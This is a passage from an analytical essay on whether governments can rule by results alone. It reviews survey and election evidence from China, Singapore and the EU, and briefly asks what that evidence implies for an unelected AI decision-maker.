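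The study shows that bad results cause unrest, but not that they reduce support for the government, since workers who strike over wages are protesting against an employer and may still think well of the party. The authorities nevertheless treated the strikes as a political problem. After a shock of that size, local spending on public security rose by 2 percent and social spending by 1.7 percent. The local party secretary also became 7.6 percentage points more likely to be moved to another job at the same level, compared with an average rate of 16.3 percent.

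The central government was more likely to move secretaries who had more strikes than others facing similar export losses, so it made some allowance for bad luck. Ordinary people seem to have made less allowance in the pollution study, where smog made worse by the weather lowered their trust in local officials.

### Corruption investigations

After taking power in 2012, Xi Jinping began an anti-corruption campaign that had investigated 350,000 officials by October 2017. Xi said it would win the people's support. To test this, Wang and Dickson, in *How corruption investigations undermine regime support*, used surveys of 3,874 people in 2010 and 4,128 people in 2014, in the same 49 cities. They compared how support changed in provinces with many investigations and in provinces with few.

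Every 200 investigations, roughly the provincial average, lowered support for the central party by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support fell only among people who had previously thought officials were honest, presumably because the news did not surprise those who already thought officials were corrupt.

The comparison seems fairly sound. Provinces with more investigations had not been poorer, less supportive or measurably more corrupt beforehand, and their support had not been diverging from that of other provinces between 2008 and 2010. Support could also appear to fall if people had merely become less afraid to criticise the party. To check for this, Wang and Dickson asked respondents about their fear of the central government, and they describe their result as robust.

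They do not claim that the campaign as a whole reduced support, because there was no province without investigations to compare the others with. The effect may also fade. In *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns*, Pan, Shu and Ye note growing evidence that investigations make a government look worse at first but eventually lead people to believe that corruption has declined.

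Support could fall without an increase in corruption because the government's actions against corruption made people more aware of it. A government that depends on a reputation for good results therefore has a reason to hide its failures, even when exposing them would help fix them.

### Credit for the centre, blame for local officials

Like other surveys in China, Duckett and Munro's found much more trust in the central government (86 percent) than in local government (52 percent).

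Part of the explanation is that local governments carry out almost all policies, so people encounter failures locally. Yao and colleagues describe a common belief in China that the central government's policies are good but local officials apply them selectively or badly. The central government can encourage this belief through the media by taking credit for popular policies and leaving local officials to be blamed for poor implementation. It also tolerates pollution protests, which target local governments and push them to obey environmental law.

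Local governments administer health insurance schemes, but only the central government seems to gain trust from them. In Birney's 2012 survey of 2,300 people, those who had encountered corruption trusted neighbourhood and provincial leaders less and were more willing to protest, but Birney found no evidence that they trusted national leaders less. Economic hardship also made people more willing to protest.

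This weakens the claim that Chinese citizens judge their rulers by results. If they did so consistently, they would also blame the central government for bad results under officials whom the party appoints and promotes. Instead, bad results can lead people to look to Beijing for help. An AI that set policies for human officials to carry out might be shielded from blame in the same way, and public trust in it would then be poor evidence of how well it governed.

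The central government can lose support too. Smog lowered satisfaction with it in Beijing, and the corruption investigations hurt support for it more clearly than support for local governments, whose corruption people already knew about. People also care about more than results. In Birney's survey, more open neighbourhood elections and ways of making suggestions to officials were associated with greater trust in neighbourhood leaders.

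### The slowdown since 2020

The studies so far cover years when the Chinese economy was still growing quickly. In 2022, strict lockdowns under the zero-COVID policy slowed growth and disrupted daily life. Protests against the lockdowns broke out in cities across China that November, and the government abruptly abandoned the policy soon afterwards. The property market, where many families had put their savings, also collapsed.

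Michael Alisky, Scott Rozelle and Martin Whyte compared surveys from 2023 with similar ones from 2004, 2009 and 2014. In the earlier surveys, most people thought that the poor lacked ability, effort or education. By 2023 the most common explanation was unequal opportunity, and an unfair economic system had risen from ninth place to third. The table gives some of the changes, as reported by Mazzocco and Kennedy, in *Is It Me or the Economic System?*

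| View | Earlier survey | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort is always rewarded in our country | 62% (2004) | 28% |
| Being rich or poor is *not* a person's own responsibility | 25% (2004) | 48% |
| Lack of ability is an important cause of poverty | Over 60% (2014) | 31% |
| Lack of effort is an important cause of poverty | Over 60% (2014) | 33% |

More people at every income level also said their family's finances had got worse. This matters because earlier optimism had made inequality easier to accept. *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows* (Feng, 2024) quotes the economist Ren Mu, who thought people in China did not really care about inequality as long as they believed they could get ahead.

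Some of the change may come from the method. Researchers interviewed between 2,500 and 3,300 people in person for the earlier surveys, while the three surveys in 2023 reached about 33,000 people online through the payment app Alipay, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese now more likely to blame being poor on inequality, unfair system*. People may be franker on a phone than to an interviewer. The researchers weighted the answers to match the census, and a drop of 34 points is probably too large for the new method to explain entirely. But the surveys can't show how much of the pessimism began with the pandemic, because none took place between 2014 and 2023.

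Later evidence is mixed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy* describes a survey in which 43 percent of respondents expected to be better off in a year and 8 percent worse off. But Caixin Global's *The Disconnect Between China's GDP and Consumer Sentiment* (2025) contrasts consumer sentiment with official growth of more than 5 percent and a record trade surplus.

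The 2023 surveys measured confidence in the economy, not support for the party, and the two may have diverged. In Edelman's survey from late 2025, Chinese respondents were less hopeful about the next generation than a year earlier, but their stated trust in the government had not fallen. If both answers are sincere, people can lose a good deal of hope and still trust the government, at least for a while. But trust may have fallen undetected if respondents are more guarded about the government than about the economy.

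### Why worse results have not brought the regime down

The shocks show that results cause some of the support, but not how much would remain if results stayed bad. Wang and Dickson found that investigations lowered support by 0.4 points from an average of about 8 out of 10, so even twice as many investigations would have left it above 7. A long national failure might reduce support far more than several small local ones combined, particularly if people stopped believing that Beijing would fix the problem.

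Diffuse support, or attachment to the system, may be one reason the regime has survived. Wang and Dickson intended their questions to measure this support, and it fell when people learned about corruption. It could still be strong enough to keep the party in power through a slump.

Fear is another explanation. *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, the paper on the 2023 surveys, finds no imminent threat to political stability, and Mazzocco and Kennedy think open challenges are unlikely because protest is so risky. They expect discontented people to work less hard, avoid attention or leave. US authorities stopped ten times as many Chinese migrants at the country's southern border in 2023 as in 2022. These migrants were a tiny share of China's population, but a survey of people still in China would have missed them.

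People may also put up with the government because they see nothing to replace it with, even if they are neither loyal nor especially afraid. Zhai points out that people may tolerate an authoritarian regime for material benefits and stability without thinking it legitimate.

All three explanations fit a country where satisfaction drops but the government stays in power, and the studies of smog, strikes and corruption cannot distinguish between them. To do that, researchers would need to see what disappointed citizens do when they can safely vote for someone else.

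## Why results-based regimes also rely on elections, ideology, co-optation and repression

China's government pays censors, teaches party doctrine in schools, stages elections it cannot lose and gives comfortable posts to people who might otherwise cause trouble. Most governments that justify their rule by results do the same things in different combinations. They would not need to if good results were enough to keep them in power. This counts against step 3 of the argument, the claim that support would last without such measures.

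Every government has bad years eventually, and one that needs something besides results to survive them does not rest on results alone. It might keep police and ideology in reserve for those years even if results are enough in good ones. But a government's use of these tools doesn't prove that it needs them, because rulers may misjudge what they need or use the police mainly to protect their own wealth.

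### Huntington's performance dilemma

About 30 countries became democracies between 1974 and 1990. *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington, 1991) lists five causes, the first of which is that authoritarian governments struggled to justify their rule. As democratic values spread and Marxism-Leninism lost its appeal, these governments had little left to justify it except performance. Many then failed economically, and some failed in war.

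Success can weaken such a government too. This is the other half of what Huntington, in *The Third Wave*, calls the performance dilemma. A junta that seizes power to defeat guerrillas has no obvious reason to stay once it has defeated them. Economic growth weakens a government more slowly, by creating an educated middle class that wants a say in how the country is run. In Taiwan and South Korea, Huntington argues, spectacular growth had laid the economic basis for democracy by the late 1980s. Chinese leaders faced similar demands in those years. They answered partly with a theory called "new authoritarianism", which held that a country at China's stage of development needed authoritarian rule, a justification that lasts only until the country reaches the next stage.

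Surveys give some support to this half of the dilemma. Andrew Nathan of Columbia University used the Asian Barometer, which covered 14 Asian countries in four rounds between 2001 and 2016. The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* reports that in all but two of the countries, people with traditional values thought their regime more legitimate, whether it was democratic or not, while people with liberal democratic values were more critical of their government. In a passage quoted in Democracy Digest's *Dictators dual dilemma autocrats digging their own graves* (2020), Nathan argues that modernisation runs counter to traditional values, so a government that modernises the country to win approval for its performance erodes the values that had helped it seem legitimate.

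Democracies are less exposed to the dilemma because voters can blame the people in office and replace them. Spain is Huntington's best example. In the last years of Francisco Franco's dictatorship, unemployment averaged about 3 percent and the economy grew by about 7 percent a year. In the first years of democracy, unemployment rose to 20 percent and growth fell below 2 percent. Yet the share of Spaniards who thought democracy was the best system for their country rose from 77 percent in 1978 to 85 percent in 1983, after a dip to 69 percent in 1980. Voters had replaced the government in 1982, and their confidence that democracy could solve Spain's problems also recovered while those problems were still unsolved.

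Spaniards may have had other reasons for their patience, including the hope of joining the European Community. Elections also do not guarantee that a democracy will survive hardship. During the Great Depression, democracy collapsed in Germany and Austria but survived in the rest of democratic Europe, including countries that suffered more. A party that cannot lose office has no equivalent way to start afresh. It can dismiss a governor or a minister, but people who blame the party itself must either put up with it or try to overthrow it.

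The dilemma describes a pressure on regimes but doesn't predict when they will collapse. China has grown far richer since Huntington wrote, and the Communist Party still governs, possibly because it changed what it delivered. In *What is the Nature of Authoritarian Regimes?*, an Oxford thesis, MacDonald points out that people who no longer worry about poverty begin to ask for hospitals and schools, which are harder to supply than growth. Unrest in the 1990s showed Chinese leaders the limits of putting growth above everything. After 2002 they redirected money towards health and education under the slogan "Harmonious Society", and MacDonald finds that the spending largely had the effect they wanted. In MacDonald's theory, authoritarian governments respond to citizens in this way only when their legitimacy is low and they expect to stay in power for a long time.

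### Legitimation, repression and co-optation

In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) argues that some autocracies last because they rest on legitimation, repression and co-optation (tying powerful people to the regime). In his later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, he matches each pillar to the people who might bring the regime down.

| Pillar | Who might threaten the regime | Typical tools |
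|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | Ordinary citizens | Growth, welfare and public order; ideology, nationalism, a leader's charisma |
| Repression | The opposition | Prison and violence; surveillance, lost jobs, limits on assembly |
| Co-optation | Rivals within the elite | Posts, seats in parliament, contracts, patronage |

Good results belong to the first pillar, which also includes ideology. The pillars can partly substitute for one another. A popular government has fewer opponents to repress, and one that has won over ambitious generals faces fewer potential leaders of a revolt. But farmers' gratitude for a new road will not stop a coup, and Gerschewski thinks the pillars mainly complement one another because each deals with a different danger.

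A dictator who co-opts a rival by promising a share of power can break the promise later. Magaloni argues in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* that party-run regimes outlast military ones because a party can make such promises more believable. If so, the Chinese party has ruled for so long partly because it shares out careers among its members, which would help it even if the public were indifferent.

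Repression is harder to combine with good results. Gerschewski distinguishes visible, high-intensity repression, such as shooting demonstrators or jailing a well-known opponent, from quieter kinds, such as surveillance or keeping someone out of a university. A government with a strong ideology can present even open violence as necessary, but one that promises prosperity and calm may damage its own case by using it. Gerschewski therefore expects autocracies to settle into one of two stable patterns. The first combines ideology, a strong party and both kinds of repression. The second combines good results, quiet repression and informal patronage, and keeps citizens out of politics instead of mobilising them.

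The second pattern is the closest this theory comes to rule by results, but it still includes repression and patronage. Because the repression is harder to see, an observer could easily credit results for obedience that partly comes from fear. In the 2020 Chinese list experiment, fear seemed to keep many respondents away from protests.

Gerschewski offered the two patterns as hypotheses and illustrated them with cases chosen to fit. Other researchers later tested the three pillars on autocracies that held elections between 1990 and 2009. They found that no pillar mattered in isolation, but combinations of pillars accounted for which regimes survived or broke down. This finding is fairly direct evidence against step 3, though the study left out regimes that hold no elections.

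### How governments justify their rule

How governments justify their rule roughly indicates what they think the public will accept. The Varieties of Democracy project asked country experts how far governments in 183 countries from 1900 to 2019 based their claim to rule on performance, legal procedures, ideology or the leader's qualities. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("almost exclusively"), the averages across all countries and years were almost equal: 2.15 for performance, 2.06 for procedures, 2.03 for ideology and 2.00 for the leader.

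Democracies relied on claims about performance more than autocracies did. Autocracies without multiparty elections for the executive relied comparatively little on performance and more on ideology and the leader. One-party states relied most on ideology. Autocracies that do hold multiparty elections used all four justifications heavily. Governments that justify their rule by results alone are therefore hard to find, and China and Singapore are not typical of unelected or barely contested rule.

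Von Soest and Grauvogel's *Identity, procedures and performance* found a similar division in experts' assessments of 98 states between 1991 and 2010. Closed regimes appealed to identity, for example through nationalism or religion, while regimes that held elections appealed to procedures. Both kinds also claimed to provide welfare and security.

Governments can change how they justify their rule when results worsen. After 2012, when Russia's economic outlook had worsened and growth was harder to boast about, the government put much more emphasis on Vladimir Putin personally. It seems to have fallen back on another justification as its economic one weakened. But this evidence comes from ratings by about five or six experts per country, who judged what governments claimed, not whether anyone believed it.

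### What elections do without real competition

In newer research, which Gerschewski reviews, scholars treat elections under dictators as useful to the ruler in several ways. Earlier scholars dismissed these elections as mere show.

Elections give the leadership information. Officials in the capital cannot easily tell which of their local subordinates are competent or loyal, because the subordinates write the reports. If turnout and the ruling party's vote suddenly drop in a governor's district where the party normally wins 90 percent, the leadership learns that something is wrong. Elections also distribute favours, since a seat in parliament gives a business owner access to ministers and a reason to want the regime to last. Finally, landslide wins make politicians hesitate to break away from the ruling party.

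These purposes conflict. A ruler learns more from an election when people vote freely and officials count honestly, but a rigged landslide frightens rivals more. The ruling party can also lose. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party won elections for decades and gained support when the economy grew. Magaloni's research, as Gerschewski summarises it, found that younger voters who had not lived through the years of economic stability removed the party in 2000. Singapore's ruling party faces a milder form of this risk in its contested elections.

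Voters in such elections do not necessarily want other candidates. In Vietnam, where the Communist Party controls who may stand, researchers ran a conjoint experiment in which about 42,000 respondents chose between invented candidates. The candidates' characteristics varied at random, so researchers could isolate the effect of each one. Respondents favoured candidates with the party's backing by 10 to 15 percent. They may have admired the party or expected its candidates to bring more money to the district. Some may have given the safe answer, although the candidates differed in several ways at once, which partly hid the reason for each choice. Whatever voters' motives, an election can show a ruling party that it has support it did not have to fabricate.

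These elections do not provide democratic authorization, because voters cannot choose a different government. But if citizens cared only about results, rulers would gain little at home by imitating democratic procedure. Rulers may hold elections partly to impress foreign lenders and donors, and the information and favours that elections provide would be useful even if the public thought voting pointless. Still, so many governments try to look elected that they probably think their citizens care whether they are.

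### The Chinese party's changing claims

Max Weber thought people accept rulers as legitimate because of tradition, a leader's charisma or impersonal law. In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, written before the 2017 party congress, the Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry finds that none of the three fits present-day China. The 1911 revolution ended traditional legitimacy, and Mao Zedong's charisma died with him in 1976. Later leaders tried to build up rules such as term limits and retirement ages, but that effort had gone into reverse under Xi Jinping.

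Perry accepts that surveys show strong support and that coercion cannot explain all of it, but she denies that support won by good results is legitimacy in Weber's sense. Weber wanted to know why some regimes keep their people's acceptance even when they perform badly. A government that people back only because it performs well does not have that kind of acceptance.

Others apply a lower standard for legitimacy. Stanford CDDRL's research brief *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy* credits leaders in China, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Singapore with "remarkable performance legitimacy" and suggests that some autocracies have delivered more than comparable democracies. Part of this disagreement is about what "legitimacy" means. If results cannot produce legitimacy by definition, step 3 fails by definition, which tells us nothing about China. The factual question is how people would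 behave in a long slump, and Perry says nobody can know this for certain while people cannot speak freely.

The Chinese Communist Party's behaviour suggests that it does not trust results to be enough. *Political Legitimacy and the People's Liberation Army* (Heath, Wang and Zheng, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, divides the party's rule into three periods. Under Mao, the party relied on his charisma and revolutionary ideology. Under Deng Xiaoping, it turned to prosperity. As growth slowed and corruption spread, Xi Jinping shifted to what the report calls national populism, which mixes patriotism, the campaign against corruption and a narrower promise of security.

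Heath and colleagues think the party's legitimacy was strongest in the early Mao years, when China was desperately poor, and that prosperity proved a weaker substitute, at least for persuading soldiers to take risks and accept losses. The Pentagon paid for this work, which concerns the Chinese army, and the boundaries between the periods are a matter of judgment. But if they are right, results are not the only source of support for an unelected government, or the strongest.

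The Chinese Communist Party did not rely on growth alone, even when growth was high. Gerschewski, citing work by Heike Holbig and Bruce Gilley, attributes the party's recovery after the 1989 Tiananmen protests to economic performance, nationalism and ideology. The Loop's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying* observes that authoritarian governments in general keep inventing new missions to win loyalty.

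Chinese officials often justify the party's rule by appealing to the people's choice. In 2015 Wang Qishan, then head of the anti-corruption campaign, told foreign visitors that the party's legitimacy came from history and from "the will and choice of the people". In Perry's account, Wang did not mention performance. *China: Democracy That Works*, a 2021 government white paper, describes the country as a "whole-process people's democracy". According to the paper, people take part at every stage of government through consultation, local elections and people's congresses, and a democracy should be judged by whether it solves their problems.

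The white paper thus makes output legitimacy part of the meaning of democracy. It also claims input legitimacy, which the government would not need to do if it thought authorization was dispensable. Chinese citizens may find this claim convincing. If they do, some of the support that surveys record is for a process they regard as democratic, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to results.

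### When the ruler also keeps the score

In *Informational Autocrats*, Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman (2019) argue that dictators now usually keep power by controlling what people know about the government's results. Instead of terrorising their people as earlier dictators did, many use propaganda to convince the public that they are competent, and censor or buy off the educated minority who know better. Guriev and Treisman find that there is less political killing than in earlier decades, that leaders talk more about performance in their speeches, and that better-informed people think less of the government than the general public does.

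Their argument changes the meaning of performance legitimacy. People may sincerely support a ruler for good results that did not happen.

Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for such exaggeration by comparing reported growth with satellite images of lights at night. Countries give off more light as their economies grow, and a statistics office cannot alter the images. Suppose that a 10 percent increase in light goes with a 3 percent increase in reported output in democracies and a 4 percent increase in dictatorships. If light tracks real output equally well in both, the dictatorships' true growth was also 3 percent, and they overstated it by a third. Using actual data, Martínez estimates that dictatorships overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent.

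The method would give misleading results if dictatorships had economies that use less light, such as ones built on mining. Martínez checked for such differences and found that they did not explain the gap. The pattern also points to manipulation, because the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate and appeared in the parts of national output that depend most on the government's own information. The estimate is an average for autocracies, so it does not show how far any one country's figures are wrong.

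Governments can also stop publishing statistics. China's official urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the statistics bureau suspended the series that August. It resumed publication in January 2024 with a new method that excluded students, and the rate was 14.9 percent. Excluding students can be justified, but the timing did not help the bureau's credibility. Governments can control discussion of past results too. Perry notes that the party forbids public discussion of its historical mistakes, even though it bases its right to rule on history.

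Rulers can end up fooling themselves. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958–61, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain from the villages based on these reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. More generally, the political scientist Andreas Schedler argues that authoritarian governments create uncertainty about what is really happening by denying people rights and liberties, so they have to manage both the threats against them and everyone's perception of those threats. MacDonald thinks citizens' groups outside state control can supply some of the missing information, but a government has to be quite confident to let them.

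This weakens step 2 as well as step 3, because a link between approval and perceived results may partly be a link between approval and official information. Governments in competitive democracies also present their records as favourably as they can, but opposition parties that want to replace them have a reason to look for errors, and newspapers can print what they find. Citizens can't judge a ruler by results unless someone outside the ruler's control measures those results, and the same would apply to an AI ruler.

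## Singapore's elections as a test of rule by results

Admirers of government by results often cite Singapore, which grew from a poor port into one of the world's richest countries under a single party, the People's Action Party (PAP). But the PAP has to face voters at least every five years, so Singapore, unlike China, has a record of how disappointed citizens vote.

### How the system works

The PAP has won at least 60 percent of the vote at every general election since independence in 1965. *Explaining Elections in Singapore* (Oliver and Ostwald, 2018) notes that it did so without the fraud and threats of violence that many dominant parties rely on. Voting is compulsory, and opposition parties can campaign and win seats.

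The contest is still uneven. Most members of parliament come from group representation constituencies, which the government introduced in 1988. Voters there choose between party teams, now of four or five candidates, and the team with the most votes takes every seat. Each team must include a candidate from an ethnic minority, which is the official reason for the scheme. But small parties must also find several credible candidates for each team, and the PAP can put a cabinet minister on a team, so voters who reject the team lose the minister too. A committee appointed by the prime minister redraws the boundaries before each election.

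The law restricts critics between elections as well. Demonstrators need a police permit, and the government must approve anyone who holds controlling shares in a newspaper company. Since 2019 ministers have been able to order corrections to online statements they consider false. PAP leaders have also sued opposition politicians for defamation and won damages large enough to bankrupt some of them, and people who are bankrupt cannot sit in parliament.

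### Votes, seats and growth

The table sets the PAP's results beside economic growth in the year before each election. The growth figures are official ones, rounded.

| Election | Growth the year before | PAP share of votes | Seats contested | Seats won by PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9% | 75.3% | 29 of 84 | 82 |
| 2006 | 7% | 66.6% | 47 of 84 | 82 |
| 2011 | 14.5% | 60.1% | 82 of 87 | 81 |
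| 2015 | 4% | 69.9% | 89 of 89 | 83 |
| 2020 | 1% | 61.2% | 93 of 93 | 83 |
| 2025 | 4% | 65.6% | 92 of 97 | 87 |

The vote shares cover only contested seats. In 2001 only about a third of the electorate could vote, so that year's 75 percent is not a national figure.

The PAP's share of seats is much larger than its share of votes. In 2025 it won 65.6 percent of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats, or 89.7 percent. A proportional share would have been about 64 seats. The largest opposition party, the Workers' Party, contested 26 seats. It won 50.1 percent of the vote where it stood (Ong 2025, *Valence Rules*), but only 10 of those seats. One reason was Tampines, a five-member constituency where it took 47.4 percent of the vote and no seats. The PAP won the other 16 seats and all 71 that the Workers' Party did not contest, five of them unopposed.

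Winner-takes-all voting exaggerates majorities in Britain too. Group constituencies make the effect lumpier, because a few thousand votes can decide five seats at once.

Across these six elections, the correlation between economic growth and the PAP's vote is close to zero, though six elections are too few to establish much. The party did very well in the 2001 recession but badly in the 2020 one. Many observers had expected frightened voters to stick with the government during the pandemic. Oliver and Ostwald (2020) argue that some voters left the PAP because by then they had other credible parties to vote for.

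### The 2011 election and what the government did about it

The economy grew by 14.5 percent in 2010, one of the fastest rates in the world. In May 2011 the PAP had its worst election result since independence. It also lost a group constituency for the first time, including the seat of the foreign minister, George Yeo.

Voters complained about how the growth had been achieved and who was gaining from it. The population had risen by almost a fifth in five years, largely through immigration. Flats had become expensive and trains crowded, while ministers earned well over a million Singapore dollars a year. The prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, apologised for the government's mistakes at a rally four days before the vote. His father, Lee Kuan Yew, instead warned the voters of Yeo's constituency that they would have five years to repent if they chose the Workers' Party, according to Aliran, a Malaysian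 reform group.

The government still had 81 of 87 seats and could have carried on as before, but the ministers responsible for housing and transport left the cabinet within weeks. The state built many more flats, paid for hundreds of extra buses and made it harder for firms to hire foreigners.

The government also appointed a committee to review ministers' pay. In 2012 it accepted the committee's proposals, which cut a new minister's salary by 37 percent to S$1.1 million and the prime minister's by 36 percent to S$2.2 million. The bonus, which had depended on economic growth alone, would now also depend on unemployment and the incomes of typical and poorer workers. It took an election to make the government accept, in effect, that it had been measuring the wrong result.

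The PAP recovered to 69.9 percent of the vote in 2015. The new policies may have helped, but Lee Kuan Yew had died that March and the country was celebrating fifty years of independence, so the election can't show how much the policies helped.

Ministers' pay has remained contentious. Their salaries did not rise again until October 2026, when they went up by as much as 9 percent (Lim, 2026, *Ministerial pay to rise by up to 9% in first adjustment*). The increase brought the salary to S$1.2 million, less than a new review committee had recommended (CNA, 2026, *Ministerial salaries to increase by up to 9% to S$1.2m*). The official benchmark is now S$1.8 million, but *$1.8 million benchmark for MR4 ministers a reference point, not an entitlement* (Shafeeq, 2026) reports that most ministers should earn about S$1.35 million by the end of the term. With nine-tenths of the elected seats, the government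 could have paid the full amount at once, but it presumably held back because voters would notice.

### What voters say mattered

After each election the Institute of Policy Studies, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, asks citizens what influenced their vote. Its *IPS Post-Election Survey 2025* polled 2,056 people online. The table shows how many called each issue "very important".

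| Issue | Very important |
|---|---|
| Cost of living | 74% |
| Good and efficient government | 69% |
| Affordable homes | 61% |
| Fairness of government policy | 57% |
| Checks and balances in parliament | 46% |
| Different views in parliament | 40% |

Results come first, but people want other things too. In the same survey, 74 percent agreed that having elected opposition members is important. Thirty-nine percent agreed that they would prefer the governing party to change every now and then, while 24 percent disagreed. Yet 63 percent thought the country had been well governed since 2020, so some people evidently approve of the government's work and would still prefer an occasional change of governing party.

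In the 2025 survey, 84 percent of respondents said they had felt free to vote as they wished, but only 51 percent thought the election system was fair to all parties, down from 79 percent in 2015. Part of that fall comes from a change in method. The 2015 survey was conducted by telephone, and the 2025 questionnaire explicitly offered a "neutral" answer, which 23 percent chose.

For *Governance and GE 2025 Outcomes*, Mathew, Tay and Teo (2025) asked 2,872 citizens to rate the government's performance on 28 issues from 1 to 9. Defence scored highest at 7.2, while ministers' salaries scored second lowest at 4.9 and cost of living lowest at 4.6. Ratings for most issues had improved since 2015, and trains gained the most, rising from 5.1 to 6.6. Many people had therefore noticed better services but were still unhappy about prices.

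In Singapore, unlike in China, researchers can check survey answers against a free vote. Among respondents who told Mathew and his colleagues how they had voted, 67.2 percent named the PAP, close to its actual vote share of 65.6 percent. This suggests that Singaporeans who answer such questions mostly answer honestly. However, 41.5 percent of the sample did not say how they had voted, and some of them may have been wary of doing so.

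In Pew Research Center polling in 2024, about four in five Singaporeans said they were satisfied with the way democracy was working in their country, among the highest shares of the countries surveyed. Only about half call the election system fair, so many are probably judging the political system by its results rather than by how open its elections are.

### Competence, or a contest with one likely winner

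Oliver and Ostwald think most PAP voters sincerely regard it as the most competent party. Nearly everyone in Singapore wants growth, safety and good housing, so parties compete over who can deliver them. Political scientists call these shared goals valence issues.

Oliver and Ostwald tested this by comparing constituencies, since the PAP usually faces a single opponent in each and some opponents are more respected than others. After the 2015 election, 93 percent of people called the PAP credible, compared with 71 percent for the Workers' Party and 26 percent for the National Solidarity Party. For each contest in 2011 and 2015, they took the gap in credibility between the two parties from the survey that followed the previous election. Where the gap was one standard deviation wider, the PAP's vote was about 3 percent higher. Policy differences, constituency size and boundary changes had no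 detectable effect.

This is decent evidence that reputation matters, but weaker evidence that the rules do not matter, because credibility was measured by party rather than by constituency, which leaves few separate comparisons. Comparing constituencies would also miss the effect of nationwide rules, such as those on newspapers and demonstrations, if they help the PAP equally everywhere.

The political scientist Lee Morgenbesser emphasizes those rules. His Griffith University research summary, *The autocratic mandate*, classes Singapore as a "competitive authoritarian" regime that weakens opposition parties and uses state resources to tilt the contest. In *Timing is Everything*, he adds that the PAP picks election dates to claim a mandate for its handling of an event or a policy. But he accepts that most citizens regard the party as legitimate because of its performance and values, and he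 thinks they hardly hold the unfair contest against it.

The two accounts overlap, because Oliver and Ostwald also think the PAP helped create the voters who now reward it. Singapore had fierce ideological politics in the 1950s. In 1963 a security operation by British, Malayan and Singaporean forces detained 130 left-wing figures, including many leaders of the PAP's main rival. Historians still disagree about whether the detainees were a communist threat or only a political one. With that rival broken, the PAP built schools, public housing and national service around the idea that a small, vulnerable country could not afford ideological quarrels.

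Later reforms tied votes more closely to services. Since 1988, members of parliament have run their constituencies' public housing estates, which house most Singaporeans. Many residents believe that estates which support the PAP get upgraded sooner. A vote for the party may therefore reflect a wish for a new lift or covered walkway rather than gratitude for good government. Democratic Audit's *Elections without democracy* (2017) argues that such practices in Singapore and Malaysia have accustomed voters to judging politicians by short-term, practical benefits.

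So voters do reward competence, but the PAP had a large part in deciding what counted as competence and who else could demonstrate it. Its lead in credibility has still narrowed. In the 2025 survey, 69 percent called the PAP credible and 65 percent called the Workers' Party credible, although the comparison with 2015 is rough because the survey method changed.

### A minister goes to prison

The PAP's claim to competence includes a claim to honesty. Its leaders have long defended high ministerial pay partly as a protection against corruption. In October 2024 a court sentenced S. Iswaran, a former transport minister, to 12 months in prison. He had admitted obstructing justice and accepting gifts from businessmen he dealt with officially. The gifts across all the charges, which included tickets to shows and the Singapore Grand Prix, were worth about S$400,000. Prosecutors had replaced the original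 corruption charges with lesser ones.

The case damaged the claim that well-paid ministers have no reason to accept favours. It also showed that investigators and courts would act against a senior member of the governing party. The judge imposed a longer sentence than the prosecution sought.

Voters seem to have noticed, since the government's rating for preventing corruption fell from 6.9 to 6.6 between 2015 and 2025, the largest fall among the 28 issues that Mathew and colleagues covered. Other scandals may have contributed, and the rating was still fairly high. But the PAP's vote share rose by more than 4 points in the election seven months after the sentence. Wang and Dickson found that investigations in China reduced support for the party that ordered them, but any such loss in Singapore was too small to outweigh whatever else was helping the PAP.

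### How much support voters can withdraw

Few Singaporeans vote expecting to change the government. Macau Daily Times' *Citizens fall back on tried and tested party*, an analysis of the 2015 election, describes them as deciding how much voice to give the opposition. Brookings found that they wanted a "co-driver", not a new driver. Opposition parties once built on this by contesting fewer than half the seats, starting in 1991, so that people could vote against the PAP knowing that it would stay in office.

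Singapore's elections let voters punish the government without removing it. In 2011 a swing of 6.5 points against the PAP cost it only one seat net, yet policies on housing, transport, immigration and ministers' pay all changed afterwards. The government learned from the vote which results people cared about, and that economic growth of 14.5 percent had not been enough. The vote was also a threat, because a few more swings of that size would have put the PAP's majority at risk.

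Nobody knows whether the PAP would hand over power if it lost an election, because it has never lost one. Even so, Singapore is a poor precedent for dispensing with elections. Its government delivers results, but voters can then withdraw some of their support, and this limited authorization has shaped the results. An AI decision-maker that no one could vote against would share only the Singapore government's record of delivering results, not the elections that helped to correct that government.

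## The European Union before and after the euro crisis

People in the European Union can safely tell a pollster that they distrust the EU, and for several years most did. This makes the EU a useful check on the evidence from China, where fear and censorship affect both what people say and what they know. Unelected officials make many of the EU's decisions. The European Commission proposes and enforces laws, and the European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. But citizens elect the European Parliament and the national governments whose ministers vote on EU laws, so the EU has never relied on results alone.

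Engel notes that output legitimacy was meant to answer critics who called the EU undemocratic. The answer seemed reasonable until 2010, when Greece could no longer borrow at an affordable rate.

### The case for insulated experts

In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, Follesdal and Hix list five common complaints about the EU's "democratic deficit". Critics say that ministers in Brussels escape the control of their national parliaments, that the European Parliament is too weak, and that European elections are about national issues. They also say that voters find the EU remote and hard to understand, and that it adopts policies many voters would reject at home.

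The political scientist Giandomenico Majone replied that the EU was mainly a regulator, and that majorities make bad regulators. Suppose ten countries each require their own safety test for toasters. If one common test replaces the ten, manufacturers save money, buyers pay less and nobody is worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Engineers can design a good test without an election, while a parliamentary majority might write one that favours factories in its own constituencies. Majone therefore wanted more openness, expertise and review by courts, but not an elected Commission.

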